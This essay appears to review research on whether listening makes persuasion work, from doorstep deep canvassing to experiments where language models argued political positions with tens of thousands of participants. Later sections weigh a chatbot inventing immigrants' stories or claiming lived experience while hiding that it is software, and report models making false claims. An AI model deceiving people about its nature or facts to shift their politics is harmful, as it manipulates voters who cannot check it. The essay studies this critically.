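Separate research has found that being listened to can change the speaker's attitude. Three of the four experiments in *Listening to Understand*, by Itzchakov and colleagues, used live Zoom conversations, with 170, 195 and 241 participants in Israel. The topics were the return of undocumented migrants to Sudan, COVID-19 vaccination certificates and universal basic income.

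In the Sudan experiment, for example, students read a newspaper article about a plan to return the migrants, said whether they supported it, and wrote a paragraph explaining why. Later they met online with a research assistant who claimed to hold the opposite view. The assistant invited them to talk about their view and listened for the rest of the ten minutes without offering any counterarguments.

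Six assistants, each with about 15 hours of training, listened well to some students and only moderately well to others. When listening well, they kept eye contact, showed interest and summarised what the student had said at least once. When listening moderately well, they gave few signals and appeared distracted at least once. Students who were listened to well rated the listening much higher (*d* = 1.08) and felt more warmth and connection with the assistant (*d* = 1.11). They also judged their own attitude to be closer to the assistant's (*d* = 0.78), by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, though both groups still considered their attitudes more different from the assistant's than similar.

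These effects are much larger than the 0.08 of a full doorstep canvass, but they measure something else. Itzchakov and colleagues interpret greater similarity as a sign that the student's view had changed, since the assistant had started on the other side. The student may instead have decided that the assistant's view had changed, or that the assistant had never disagreed very strongly. Ren and Schaumberg found that speakers rate listeners who disagree with them as worse listeners, so a student who felt well heard may have inferred that the assistant partly agreed. Also, 44 per cent of the students had said they were neutral about the plan, and it is unclear what the opposing position would be for them.

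The later experiments are more persuasive on this point because they also measured how extreme people's attitudes were, and good listening made those attitudes less extreme. Itzchakov and colleagues propose that speakers who feel at ease with a listener stop defending their position and start examining it, and so notice its weaknesses and their own biases. They call this examination self-insight. Most of the effects also held for people who were certain of their views or saw them as moral matters, whom one would expect to be hardest to shift.

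Moin, Itzchakov and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides*, tested whether ordinary people can learn to listen like this to someone they disagree with. The BBC and the British Council were running an international course for adults aged 18 to 34, with six hours of training over three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to take the course before or after a test conversation about a subject on which they and their partner strongly disagreed. The analysis covered 163 people who had taken the course and 157 who had not yet taken it.

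Observers judged that people who had taken the course listened better. Those people also reported more intimacy with their partners and showed signs of greater self-insight, which in turn was associated with more attitude change. But the measure of attitude change was people's own sense of having changed, and those who had just spent six hours learning to be open-minded may well have reported being so even if their attitudes had not changed. The observers were also volunteers who helped run the course, and they saw only some of the conversations.

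Who stayed in the study could also have biased the results. The course had 870 trainees, but the analysis included only the 320 who agreed to take part and completed everything their group required. If people who disliked the training dropped out, those who remained would have been unusually receptive to it, while the waiting group would have lost nobody for that reason. Moin and colleagues call their test "semi-causal", which seems fair. The course also both trained people to listen and gave them partners who listened, so a change of mind could have come from listening carefully to an opponent instead of from being heard by one.

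### Examining one's own view and accepting someone else's

Listening can make people's views less extreme without making someone else's story more persuasive, because self-examination and persuasion draw on different material.

Suppose someone opposes in-state tuition for unauthorised immigrants and has never met a student affected by it. Talking to a good listener might help them realise that they are less sure than they thought, or that their real worry is cost. But they could reflect for an hour without learning what it is like to grow up in a state and then be charged tuition as an outsider. A story can teach them this whether or not the person telling it has listened well.

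The outcomes also differ, because attitudes can soften without changing the average attitude, which is what campaigners want to change. Even where softening does change the average, as in the top row of the congestion-charge table, the story could add the same amount of support whether the listener is good or bad.

However, listening can sometimes move attitudes in a particular direction. Itzchakov and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which good listening reduced speakers' prejudice more than moderate listening did. The story in the experiment by Santoro and colleagues also reduced prejudice. Listening may have this effect because many people already think prejudice is wrong, so examining their own gives them a reason to reduce it. Few people hold a comparable standard for tuition fees. If this is right, listening should persuade by itself when it draws attention to a conflict between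 people's attitudes and their principles, and have little effect when there is no such conflict. Researchers could test this by using the same listeners on both kinds of subject.

### How large a benefit could the experiment have missed?

Santoro and colleagues call their experiment well powered, and it was several times larger than any of the live listening experiments in Israel. But interaction effects are hard to measure, and a finding of "just as effective" can be consistent with a fairly wide range of true differences.

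A rough calculation shows how wide the confidence interval could be. If the 1,485 participants were split evenly among the four conversations and their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the congestion-charge example, the standard error of the interaction would be about 2.6 points. An estimate of exactly zero would then be compatible with a true listening bonus of up to about 5 points, or a *d* of 0.20. If researchers adjusted for participants' earlier answers, and those had a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, the limit would fall to about 3 points, or a *d* of 0.12.

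On the doorstep, the full conversation about immigrants had an effect of 0.12 on voters who got as far as giving an opinion. So even the narrower range could include an added effect from listening as large as the entire effect of a deep canvass. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a story can persuade people without good listening, but weaker evidence that listening adds nothing. A campaign making hundreds of thousands of calls might care about an added effect of one point, but detecting it would take a far larger experiment.

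Much also depends on how the canvassers behaved when they were not listening well. Ordinary conversation already includes a fair amount of listening, which can make the contrast small. In *The effects of listening on speaker and listener*, people talked about their strengths of character, and training made only a small difference to how well their partners listened. Both groups listened well, perhaps because the subject was so pleasant. Researchers can widen the contrast by having the poor listener look bored or check a phone, as the actor did in one of the videos that Itzchakov and colleagues used, but then they are partly measuring the effect of rudeness.

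Participants in the immigration experiment noticed the difference between the good listeners and the other canvassers. But the result applies only to the range of behaviour the canvassers showed. A civil but inattentive canvasser may do as well as an attentive one, but one who interrupts and sneers could still ruin the effect of a good story.

Listening could also help a campaign just by keeping people talking, but an experiment with willing participants would miss most of that benefit. The people in this one had agreed to a video call, so a canvasser could expect most of them to stay for the story. Voters at the door had made no such agreement, and many broke off the full immigration conversation, some perhaps before hearing the story. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to randomise listening at the door and count everyone who answered, including those who left early.

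Finally, the experiment covered one issue and one conversation per person. Immigration suits stories about individuals better than some other subjects do. A canvasser without a good story has to rely more on argument, and whether listening would help in that case is untested. The story's effect lasted at least five weeks, but with only one conversation, canvassers couldn't build on the better impression that listening had made. Someone who felt heard the first time might be more willing to talk again, or to trust the same person on another subject.

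## Language models told to listen first, compared with models told to give facts

Detecting a one-percentage-point gain in persuasion from listening would take far more conversations than professional canvassers could hold, but language models can hold that many cheaply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom across three experiments. Models told to listen before arguing persuaded people less than models given no advice on strategy.

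The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take surveys. Each participant rated their agreement with three statements about a policy from 0 to 100, explained their view in a text box, and then chatted with a model by text. The policies came from a list of 707 positions on subjects such as health care, housing, taxation and immigration. Participants had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten. The conversations lasted seven turns, or nine minutes, on average. Afterward, participants answered the same questions again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

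### Eight ways of telling a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, the written instructions a model receives before a chat begins. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The deep-canvassing prompt told it to draw out the user's views thoroughly before giving its arguments. The table shows how each prompt compared with the basic one, averaged over four rounds of conversations (two in the first experiment and one in each of the others).

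| Prompt | What the model had to do | Difference from basic prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation, lowest and highest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.0–21.8 |
| Mega | Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | 3.4–12.4 |
| Debate | Use the rhetoric of parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 3.9–12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 3.3–12.0 |
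| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | 2.2–6.9 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 1.6–4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the user's values | −0.78 | 1.0–2.2 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views, then argue | −1.53 | 0.9–2.5 |

With the basic prompt, models moved opinion by 8.34 points relative to the control group. With the information prompt they moved it by 10.60 points, which is 27 per cent more. Deep canvassing, which told models to listen first, had the smallest effect, but it still moved opinion by just under seven points. That is 1.53 points less than the basic prompt (standard error 0.22), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

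The shortfall was 1.5 points in the first round, 0.7 in each of the next two, and 3.5 in the last. Neither 0.7-point difference was statistically significant on its own. The last round used only commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, and some of these were the strongest persuaders in the project. The gap may have been larger in that round because leaving arguments out of a turn reduces persuasion more when the persuader argues well.

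A model might also fail to follow its instructions. To check, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, grade 1,000 of the conversations for the presence of each strategy. On average, the strategy in the prompt received the highest grade. The researchers advise caution because no human raters checked the grades.

### How much of the gap facts can explain

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the ranking mainly by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated strongly (0.87) with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across everything the researchers varied, including the model and its training, claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in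 persuasive effects.

But making fewer claims explains only a small part of deep canvassing's poor result. Models with that prompt made between 0.7 and 2.0 fewer claims per conversation than models with the basic prompt, depending on the round. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for a shortfall of 0.2 to 0.6 points. The actual shortfalls were 0.7 to 3.5 points.

Models told to use moral reframing made almost exactly as many factual claims as models told to listen first (deep canvassing). Deep canvassing still did worse in two of the four rounds, by about 1.0 and 1.6 points. In the other two, the two methods finished within half a point of each other. Something besides the number of facts must account for the larger gaps, most likely the reasons a model gives that aren't factual claims. "It would be unfair to make pensioners pay for this" is one such reason to oppose a policy. A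 model that spends its turns asking questions gives fewer reasons of this kind, as well as fewer facts.

Other evidence also suggests that the number of claims is an imperfect guide to persuasiveness. In the last round, models that emphasised what other people think made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4 for the basic prompt, but were 0.9 points less persuasive. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the claims, so a prompt that increases the number of claims may also change other things that affect persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also very uncertain because it is based on only eight prompts. The estimate is 0.77, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.09 to 0.99.

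Participants' ratings are consistent with the counts, since the prompts that left people feeling they had learned a lot were also more persuasive. This is weaker support than it looks, because people who have just changed their minds have a reason to report that they learned something.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later tested the same information prompt, word for word, on seven leading models of 2025 and 19,145 Americans. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state tuition for unauthorised immigrants. Measured only by whether people ended up on the model's side, the information prompt had no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. It appeared to help Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 percentage points to 11.

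This contradicts the *Science* result less than it seems to. On the full five-point attitude scale, the information prompt was slightly ahead on both issues in both experiments, by the equivalent of 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points. Giving facts may still make most models a little more persuasive, but clearly not all of them.

The information prompt, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, includes instructions to lead with new evidence and build a logical case instead of making emotional appeals. These instructions affect the model's manner as well as its content, so the 3.8-point gap between the information and deep-canvassing prompts does not isolate the difference between giving facts and listening.

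With the information prompt, 62 per cent of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with the other prompts. The false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive.

### Why the result does not settle the question about listening

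The deep-canvassing prompt differed greatly from actual deep canvassing, and it took away arguments while adding listening. The experiment therefore does not show that listening is useless or harmful to an AI persuader.

The largest omission is the exchange of stories. In their one-line description of the prompt, Hackenburg and colleagues mention only eliciting views and then arguing. Kalla and Broockman's doorstep conversation about immigrants lost most of its effect without the exchange of stories. The *Science* study also tested a storytelling prompt, which did no better than the basic prompt. That is not a fair test of a canvasser's story, because a model has no personal experiences and has to invent a story or pass on someone else's. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues have since had a model conduct a full deep canvass.

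Listening also used up turns. Suppose that persuasion builds up evenly over an average conversation, so that each of the seven turns with the basic prompt is worth about 1.2 points, and that a model told to listen first finishes 1.5 points behind the basic prompt. If it spent one turn drawing out the user's views, it lost 1.2 points' worth of argument, and being heard did not help persuade the user. If it spent two turns, it lost 2.4 points' worth, so being heard added almost a point. Persuasion probably doesn't build up so evenly, but a negative result for the prompt is still compatible with a positive effect of listening.

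The problem is worse for short conversations. Participants could stop after two turns and still receive their fixed payment, so anyone who left then might have answered the model's questions and heard little or none of its case. A campaign has to accept this drawback, since voters leave early too, but it comes from delaying the argument and doesn't show that people dislike being asked what they think.

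The motivational interview that Argyle and colleagues tested also replaced arguments with listening. To isolate the effect of listening, researchers would have to keep the arguments the same and add listening, even though this would make the conversation longer.

Models told to listen first may have had little to listen to. In Chen and colleagues' text chats, the median participant typed 68 words, while the model wrote more than 600. They did not use a deep-canvassing prompt, which would presumably have drawn out more, but few people will type as much as they would say aloud to a sympathetic stranger. In the *Science* experiments, participants had also just explained their views in a text box, so a model that began by asking for them may have seemed repetitive.

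Chatbots ask questions and acknowledge people's concerns without special instructions. In the second experiment of the 2026 benchmark, three of the four models asked participants about their situation and priorities fairly often when told only to persuade. If the models in the *Science* study behaved similarly, the deep-canvassing prompt only added listening to conversations that already had some.

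The choice of topics also matters. Most of the 707 positions concerned general policy, so there may have been no group for the user to sympathise with, as there was in the doorstep canvasses. Nonjudgmental listening has less to offer someone who is merely unsure about a tax. This objection is limited, however, because the doorstep conversation about immigrants also shifted views on policy.

A persuader who listens can find out why someone holds a view and tailor the case accordingly, but this potential benefit looks small. In the first *Science* experiment, the researchers added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to some models' prompts, so those models had this information without having to draw it out in conversation. Later they trained models on personal data of this kind. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average across all these methods. So if listening is to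 help an AI persuader much, the benefit will have to come from how people respond to being heard rather than from what the model learns about them.

### Rapport in the 2026 benchmark

Chen and colleagues looked at whether conversations that contained more rapport had changed more minds, without telling any model to build it. They gave a small model, GPT-5 mini, batches of more and less persuasive conversations and asked what might explain the difference. From its answers they drew up a list of ten strategies, and GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each one. One of the strategies, "rapport and affirmation", meant validating the user's concerns or feelings, and politeness alone did not earn a high rating.

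Each additional point for rapport was associated with 0.12 points more attitude change on the five-point scale, or about three percentage points. Among conversations with the same model and prompt, the figure was 0.16. Asking about the user's situation and responding to the user's own claims were also associated with more persuasion, while challenging and rebutting the user was associated with considerably less (−0.33). Named sources and statistics made no detectable difference. On their face, these figures suggest that listening warmly is more persuasive than debating with evidence, which is almost the opposite of the *Science* ranking.

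But the researchers randomly assigned the models and prompts, not the amount of rapport. A model adapts to the person it is talking to, and it is easier to affirm someone who is starting to agree. In one example conversation printed by Chen and colleagues, a participant says they are undecided about in-state tuition. They later concede that the model has made a fair point, and the model replies with appreciation, calling this a big step. The conversation received the top rating for rapport. Some of that rapport came after the participant had begun to change their mind, so it can't have caused the change.

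Urging people to act, for instance by contacting their representatives, had the strongest association of any strategy (0.38). In another printed example, the model tells the participant to lobby only after remarking that the two of them agree. The reverse probably happens with rebuttal, because a model has more to rebut when the participant keeps objecting. Comparing conversations within one model and prompt doesn't solve this problem, because it removes differences between models but not between participants.

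The outcome of a conversation may also have biased its ratings. GPT-5.2 was told to judge only the persuader's messages, but it read the whole conversation, including replies from people who were visibly softening. It could therefore have rated the same words as warmer when the person was persuaded. A research assistant who reviewed 100 conversations agreed reasonably well with the model's rapport ratings (a correlation of 0.61), but a human reading the same replies could have the same bias.

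The differences between models give little support to the idea that rapport makes a model more persuasive. Grok 4 had the highest average rapport rating with either prompt, about 3.5, but was the least persuasive of the four models. The information prompt lowered GPT-5's rapport rating from 3.3 to 2.7, made it ask fewer questions, and nearly halved its persuasive effect. But the same prompt also led it to make fewer moral appeals, hedge more, and issue fewer calls to action, so the loss of rapport may not explain the smaller effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became slightly less affirming with the information prompt, and if anything it became more persuasive. Chen and colleagues describe the associations as exploratory and say that only random assignment of the strategies could establish causation.

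### Whether a conversation beats a single message

A static message can't listen, so if conversations persuade no better than messages, listening can explain little of a conversation's effect. In two of the *Science* experiments, some participants read a 200-word message by a model instead of chatting with it. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. Hackenburg and colleagues put these gains at 41 and 52 per cent, although 2.9 points on a base of 6.1 is nearer 48.

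In experiments by Argyle and colleagues on immigration (1,862 people) and schools (1,819), GPT-4 sent some participants a single generic message, sent others a single message tailored to their characteristics, and argued its case with a third group over six turns. All three approaches had about the same effect. One-sentence summaries of what the model had argued overlapped strongly across the approaches, so its arguments do not seem to have been worse in the conversations.

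The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Argyle and colleagues measured total effects of only 2.5 to 4 points. A gain of 41 to 52 per cent on effects of that size would be between one and two points, and they calculated that they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5. They can rule out a large advantage for conversation, but not the proportional advantage that the *Science* study found.

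The conversations were also longer in the *Science* study, averaging nine minutes, compared with a few minutes at most in the earlier experiments. Most people can read 200 words in about a minute, so those who chatted with GPT-4o probably saw more arguments and spent longer thinking about the subject. Either could account for the extra three points, even if the back-and-forth had no effect. A better comparison would give some people a static text as long as the conversation, such as the transcript of a chat between the model and somebody else.

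Comparisons with advertising have the same ambiguity. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots raised the share of people who supported in-state tuition by 20 percentage points, and a 43-second video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The chatbot conversations lasted several minutes and contained hundreds of words, so the difference combines the effects of format, length and who made the case.

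Conversation may have benefits that measures of persuasion miss. Argyle and colleagues also asked whether participants saw people on the other side as reasonable and worthy of respect. Both kinds of conversation, including the motivational interview, increased this respect when the topic was schools, but neither did when it was immigration. If being heard had caused the increase, it should have appeared on both issues. The researchers suspect that the content caused it, because the model argued for tolerance in many of the conversations about schools.

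Conversation's advantage over a static message may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the round that included a static message, the conversation's effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the message's from 6.1 to 3.0. This left almost no difference between them, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lasting advantage of a point or so. The figures pool all eight prompts, so they don't show whether people kept more of their new opinion when the model had listened first. That matters because doorstep deep canvassing was unusual for how long its small effects lasted.

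## An AI that conducts a deep canvass about immigration

The deep-canvassing prompt in the *Science* study instructed models to listen before arguing but left out the exchange of stories, which the doorstep experiments suggest matters most. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested a conversation that included stories. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with a language model about undocumented immigration or, in a conversation with a matching structure, about their smartphone preferences.

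Immediately afterwards, the people who had talked about immigration were less prejudiced against immigrants than the smartphone group (*d* = −0.12) and more supportive of pro-immigration policies (*d* = 0.14). Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, their prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100.

These effects are small, and their exact size is uncertain. In a simple comparison of two groups this large, the standard error of *d* is about 0.06, so the immediate effect on prejudice could be close to zero or as large as 0.24. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that range. The later result is more certain, since its p-value of 0.005 implies a true reduction of about one to four points.

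### From a question to a story

Costello and colleagues coded the transcripts with help from a language model to find which parts of the conversation predicted changes in attitude. The best predictor, for both prejudice and policy attitudes, was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's experience with immigration, the participant acknowledged having none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information did not predict change.

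Suppose a participant says that hardly any immigrants live in their town and that they have never really known one. The model might then describe a man who has repaired roofs in the same county for fifteen years and drives to work every morning afraid of being stopped. The participant now has a particular person to think about, which they didn't have when they first gave their opinion.

In this sequence, the participant had no experience of immigration to share, and the model supplied the story. This resembles perspective-getting, which Kalla and Broockman found reduced prejudice even without a story from the voter.

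The transcripts cannot establish that the sequence caused the change, because the participant supplied part of it. People who have never known an immigrant may hold their views less firmly than people who have employed, married or quarrelled with one. If people without such experience soften after any friendly conversation about immigration, the sequence would predict change even if the story had no effect, because the model would tell its story mainly to them. Similarly, someone who answers the opening question with a grievance may be hard to persuade whatever comes next.

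The weak results for information may have a similar explanation. A participant who keeps asking what immigrants cost in taxes will get more facts from the model, and may also be a committed opponent of immigration. When researchers compare many sequences, the top-ranked one also tends to look stronger than it is, because chance helped it rank first.

Other experiments suggest that facts can help. In the *Science* study, the information prompt was the most persuasive of the eight. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported a study in which a chatbot used facts to answer antisemitic conspiracy theories. The ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that these conversations durably weakened the beliefs and made people more favourable towards Jews. So facts can improve feelings about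 a group, at least when hostility rests partly on a false claim that a chatbot can rebut.

*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda and Dovidio, 2026) has the same difficulty with transcripts. In the experiment, 658 White American adults had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o. Depending on the group, the model presented Latino immigrants as fellow Americans, as both Latino and American, or as culturally separate, or it discussed something unrelated. Participants whose own wording moved closer to the language of shared identity were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, but the change in wording could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

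### What the smartphone conversation rules out

The control conversation was a good choice because people in both groups chatted with an AI that asked for their views. A pleasant mood or gratitude for the attention should have affected both groups about equally, so neither can easily explain why only one group became less prejudiced against immigrants.

The experiment therefore shows that the conversation as a whole worked, but not which part was responsible, because every participant who discussed immigration had the same kind of conversation. No group heard the immigrant's story without the model first showing interest in their views, and none discussed immigration with an attentive model that left out the story.

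The experiment by Santoro and colleagues did include both of these groups, with human canvassers, and the story worked about as well when the canvasser listened badly. If the same is true of a language model, the story could account for most of what Costello and colleagues found, and the model's questions would matter mainly because they led up to the story. This is the likelier reading, but its evidence comes from video conversations with people, and participants may respond differently to attention from software.

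The direct test would be easier to run with a model than it was with canvassers. Software can insert the same story, word for word, into an attentive conversation and a curt one, whereas a canvasser told to listen badly may also tell the story badly. Researchers could also give the story to people however they answer the question about experience, which would show whether the story works only on people without that experience.

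Measuring how people felt during the conversation would not be a substitute. Kalla and Broockman reported that hearing an immigrant's story affected several things that might reduce prejudice, and concluded that the method works through multiple mechanisms. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) uses their study as one of its main examples of a common inference that needs more assumptions than researchers usually state. A story may make people feel understood and also make them less prejudiced without the first causing the second.

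### Compared with human canvassers

The model's immediate effects look much like those of a human canvass on the same issue. Kalla and Broockman's full conversation about immigrants had an effect of 0.12 on voters who got as far as giving an opinion. That is a fairer comparison than the 0.08 for everyone reached, because the model's participants had already agreed to take part, while a voter at the door can refuse.

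The timing of the measurements favours the model, however. Costello and colleagues took their first measurement straight after the conversation, when people remember it best and can most easily guess what the researchers hope to find. The doorstep figure is an average over surveys taken up to about four and a half months later. The two studies also used different questions to measure prejudice and policy support.

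The size of the model's lasting effect is less certain than the 2.56-point figure suggests. *Deep canvassing using AI*, an earlier version of the paper, analysed 1,111 people and reported immediate effects of *d* = 0.13 on prejudice and 0.15 on policy. It reported that after five weeks these effects had fallen to between 30 and 40 per cent of their initial size, which for prejudice would be a *d* of about 0.04 or 0.05.

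That figure does not fit the later one. For 2.56 points to equal a *d* of 0.05, answers would need a standard deviation of about 50 points, the maximum on a 100-point scale, which would require half the participants to answer 0 and the other half 100. With a more ordinary standard deviation of 25, 2.56 points would be a *d* of 0.10, or most of the original effect. Costello and colleagues probably changed the outcome or the analysis between versions, for instance by reporting one question instead of an index. There is good evidence that some reduction in prejudice persisted, but it could be a third of the original effect or nearly all of it.

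The summary of the later version also gives a five-week result only for prejudice, but a campaign that wants votes for a policy would care more about policy support. In door-to-door canvassing, the advantage of the full conversation over the abbreviated one held up better for policy support than for prejudice.

Even a partly lasting effect is notable, since effects faded much faster in another experiment with a model. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o talk to Americans about transgender rights in November 2024. Participants first answered a questionnaire about their moral values, such as how much weight they give to fairness or loyalty, and the model then made its case in terms of those values over about six exchanges. The immediate effects ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations but were much smaller a week later.

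The two experiments differ in too many other ways, including the issue, to show that the effects of stories last while those of appeals to values fade. Crabtree and colleagues gave their control group no conversation. As a result, 12.2 per cent of the people assigned to talk with the model left before the end of the first survey, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. If opponents of transgender rights were the most likely to leave, the remaining participants would look more supportive even if nobody had changed their mind. Crabtree and colleagues still found effects after reweighting their data to correct for this, though reweighting may not remove all of the bias. Giving both groups a conversation, as Costello and colleagues did, reduces the difference in dropout itself.

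### Whose story a machine can tell

When a canvasser describes crossing a border as a child, a voter may feel moved to share something equally personal. A language model can ask for the participant's story, but it can't offer one of its own because it has had no childhood and has no undocumented friends.

How serious this is depends on why canvassers' stories work. If they work because the canvasser has taken a risk by confiding in a stranger, the model lacks something essential. If they work because the voter learns what an immigrant's life is like, anyone can pass the story on, including a model.

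The evidence from human canvassing mostly favours the second explanation. The immigration canvass was designed from the start for a range of messengers. The California Immigrant Policy Center's *Deep Canvass Deep Change* (2019) lists undocumented people, their relatives and friends, and allies among those who can use it effectively. Kalla told INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper, that the canvasser's personal story is the most important one in the conversation, but that it does not matter who the canvasser is. An ally's personal story can be about somebody else. In the canvassing experiment about transgender people, canvassers who only showed and discussed a video of a woman they had not necessarily met did as well as those who also exchanged stories of their own.

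Still, a voter watching that video could see that the woman existed, and an ally who talks about a friend is vouching for the friend. A chatbot offers neither assurance. Its designers have three options.

The first is to give the AI real stories about other people. Offer-Westort and colleagues did this with an agent that canvassed over social media about prejudice against transgender people. They adapted scripts that transgender people's allies had used in the original doorstep study. The agent used language-processing software to detect which topic a person had raised, then sent a relevant message written in advance. The message might contain information or somebody else's experience, and the agent encouraged the person to consider that point of view.

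Such an agent can respond to a topic but has little ability to paraphrase what someone has said or ask an apt follow-up question, so it offers only a limited form of nonjudgmental listening. University of Chicago's *Response Adaptive Experiments* reports that the study ran on Facebook Messenger in spring 2023 and collected more than 5,000 survey responses. It also reports that attitudes improved relative to a control group, even though participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. If that is right, a third person's story can affect people without their believing that a human is listening.

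The estimated effects were positive and statistically significant after Offer-Westort and colleagues adjusted and reweighted the data. But the two groups had lost participants unevenly, so the researchers also calculated how large or small the effect could be under extreme assumptions about the people who left. That range included zero, so the experiment is encouraging for software that tells other people's stories, but its results are compatible with no effect.

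The second option is to let the model invent a new immigrant for every conversation, perhaps a dairy worker for a farmer and a nurse for someone whose mother is in hospital. This is honest if the model presents the person as an illustration. If it presents the person as real, it is making a false claim that a participant would find almost impossible to check. The better the story fits the participant, the less it reveals about immigrants in general, because the model has chosen the details for their effect.

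The third is for the model to claim the experience as its own, by saying that its parents crossed the desert or its neighbour was deported. Someone who knows they are talking to software has no reason to believe this, so the claim works best when the model also hides that it is software. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, American campaigns have been trying out AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. These campaigns may be tempted to hide the AI, since a text message shows very little about its sender.

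Costello and colleagues' model told stories about immigrants, so its most predictive sequence did not depend on a life story of its own. In their summary of the experiment, they do not specify whether these immigrants were real or invented. If the effect depends on participants believing that an invented person exists, it comes from deception and might disappear once they learn the truth. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same story and randomly varying whether the model presents it as a real case, an illustration or its own experience. If all three versions worked equally well, lying about the story's origin would not make it more persuasive.

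### Whether stories outlast other arguments

In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) directly compared an AI's stories with its other arguments about whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. Most economists favour allowing such sales, while the public is divided. Sheen followed participants for longer than Costello and colleagues did.

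Sheen randomly assigned 632 Americans to write a paragraph about their own view or to have a short exchange with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model argued from overall benefit or moral duty, appealed to emotion, or told a story. Participants could reply three times, and the exchange took about four minutes. They rated their support from 1 to 9 before and after, and again one, seven and eighteen weeks later, by which time 350 remained.

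The table shows how far each group moved from its own starting point. Each *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so these values are not comparable with the deep canvassing effects given above.

| What participants did | Immediately | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a story | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Read arguments from overall benefit | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
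| Read arguments from moral duty | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Read emotional appeals | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Wrote about their own view | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Sheen concludes that only stories were still effective at seven weeks. The story group's change was the only significant one (p = 0.045), but the group that read about overall benefit had changed almost as much (p = 0.08), and the groups did not differ significantly from one another. By the final survey, the story group's change was no longer significant (p = 0.055), and the group that read about overall benefit had changed slightly more.

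Support in the four AI groups combined rose from 3.95 at the start to 4.27 after eighteen weeks, but the change was not significantly larger than the control group's at either seven or eighteen weeks. The thesis is good evidence that a brief exchange with a model can shift opinion for a week. It gives little reason to think that the effects of the model's stories last longer than those of its arguments.

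In a second study, on kidney sales and free trade, Sheen found that people who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, while remembering the argument accurately made no difference. Vividness might help a new attitude last, but it is just as possible that a conversation that changes someone's mind is easier to remember.

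## Chatbots that make their case in a warm, receptive or neutral manner

The deep-canvassing experiment did not vary how attentive the model was, but other researchers have varied a chatbot's manner while it argues a case. Their results are relevant to listening only if people can feel heard by software, and there is good evidence that they can.

### Feeling heard by a machine

In an early test, *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked participants to describe a complicated situation in their lives, then gave them a reply. Either a person or an AI wrote the reply, and the researchers separately varied which of the two they named as the author. People felt more heard when an AI had actually written the reply, but less heard when they believed one had. The researchers' university, the University of Southern California (USC, 2024), reports that the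 two effects were about the same size. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt equally heard by the AI and the human writers when the labels were accurate. However, the human writers had no training in giving support, which makes them a weak comparison.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some to a human. Participants rated those replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. An AI canvasser that writes "my heart goes out to you" therefore probably loses more by being known as an AI than one that accurately sums up what the person said.

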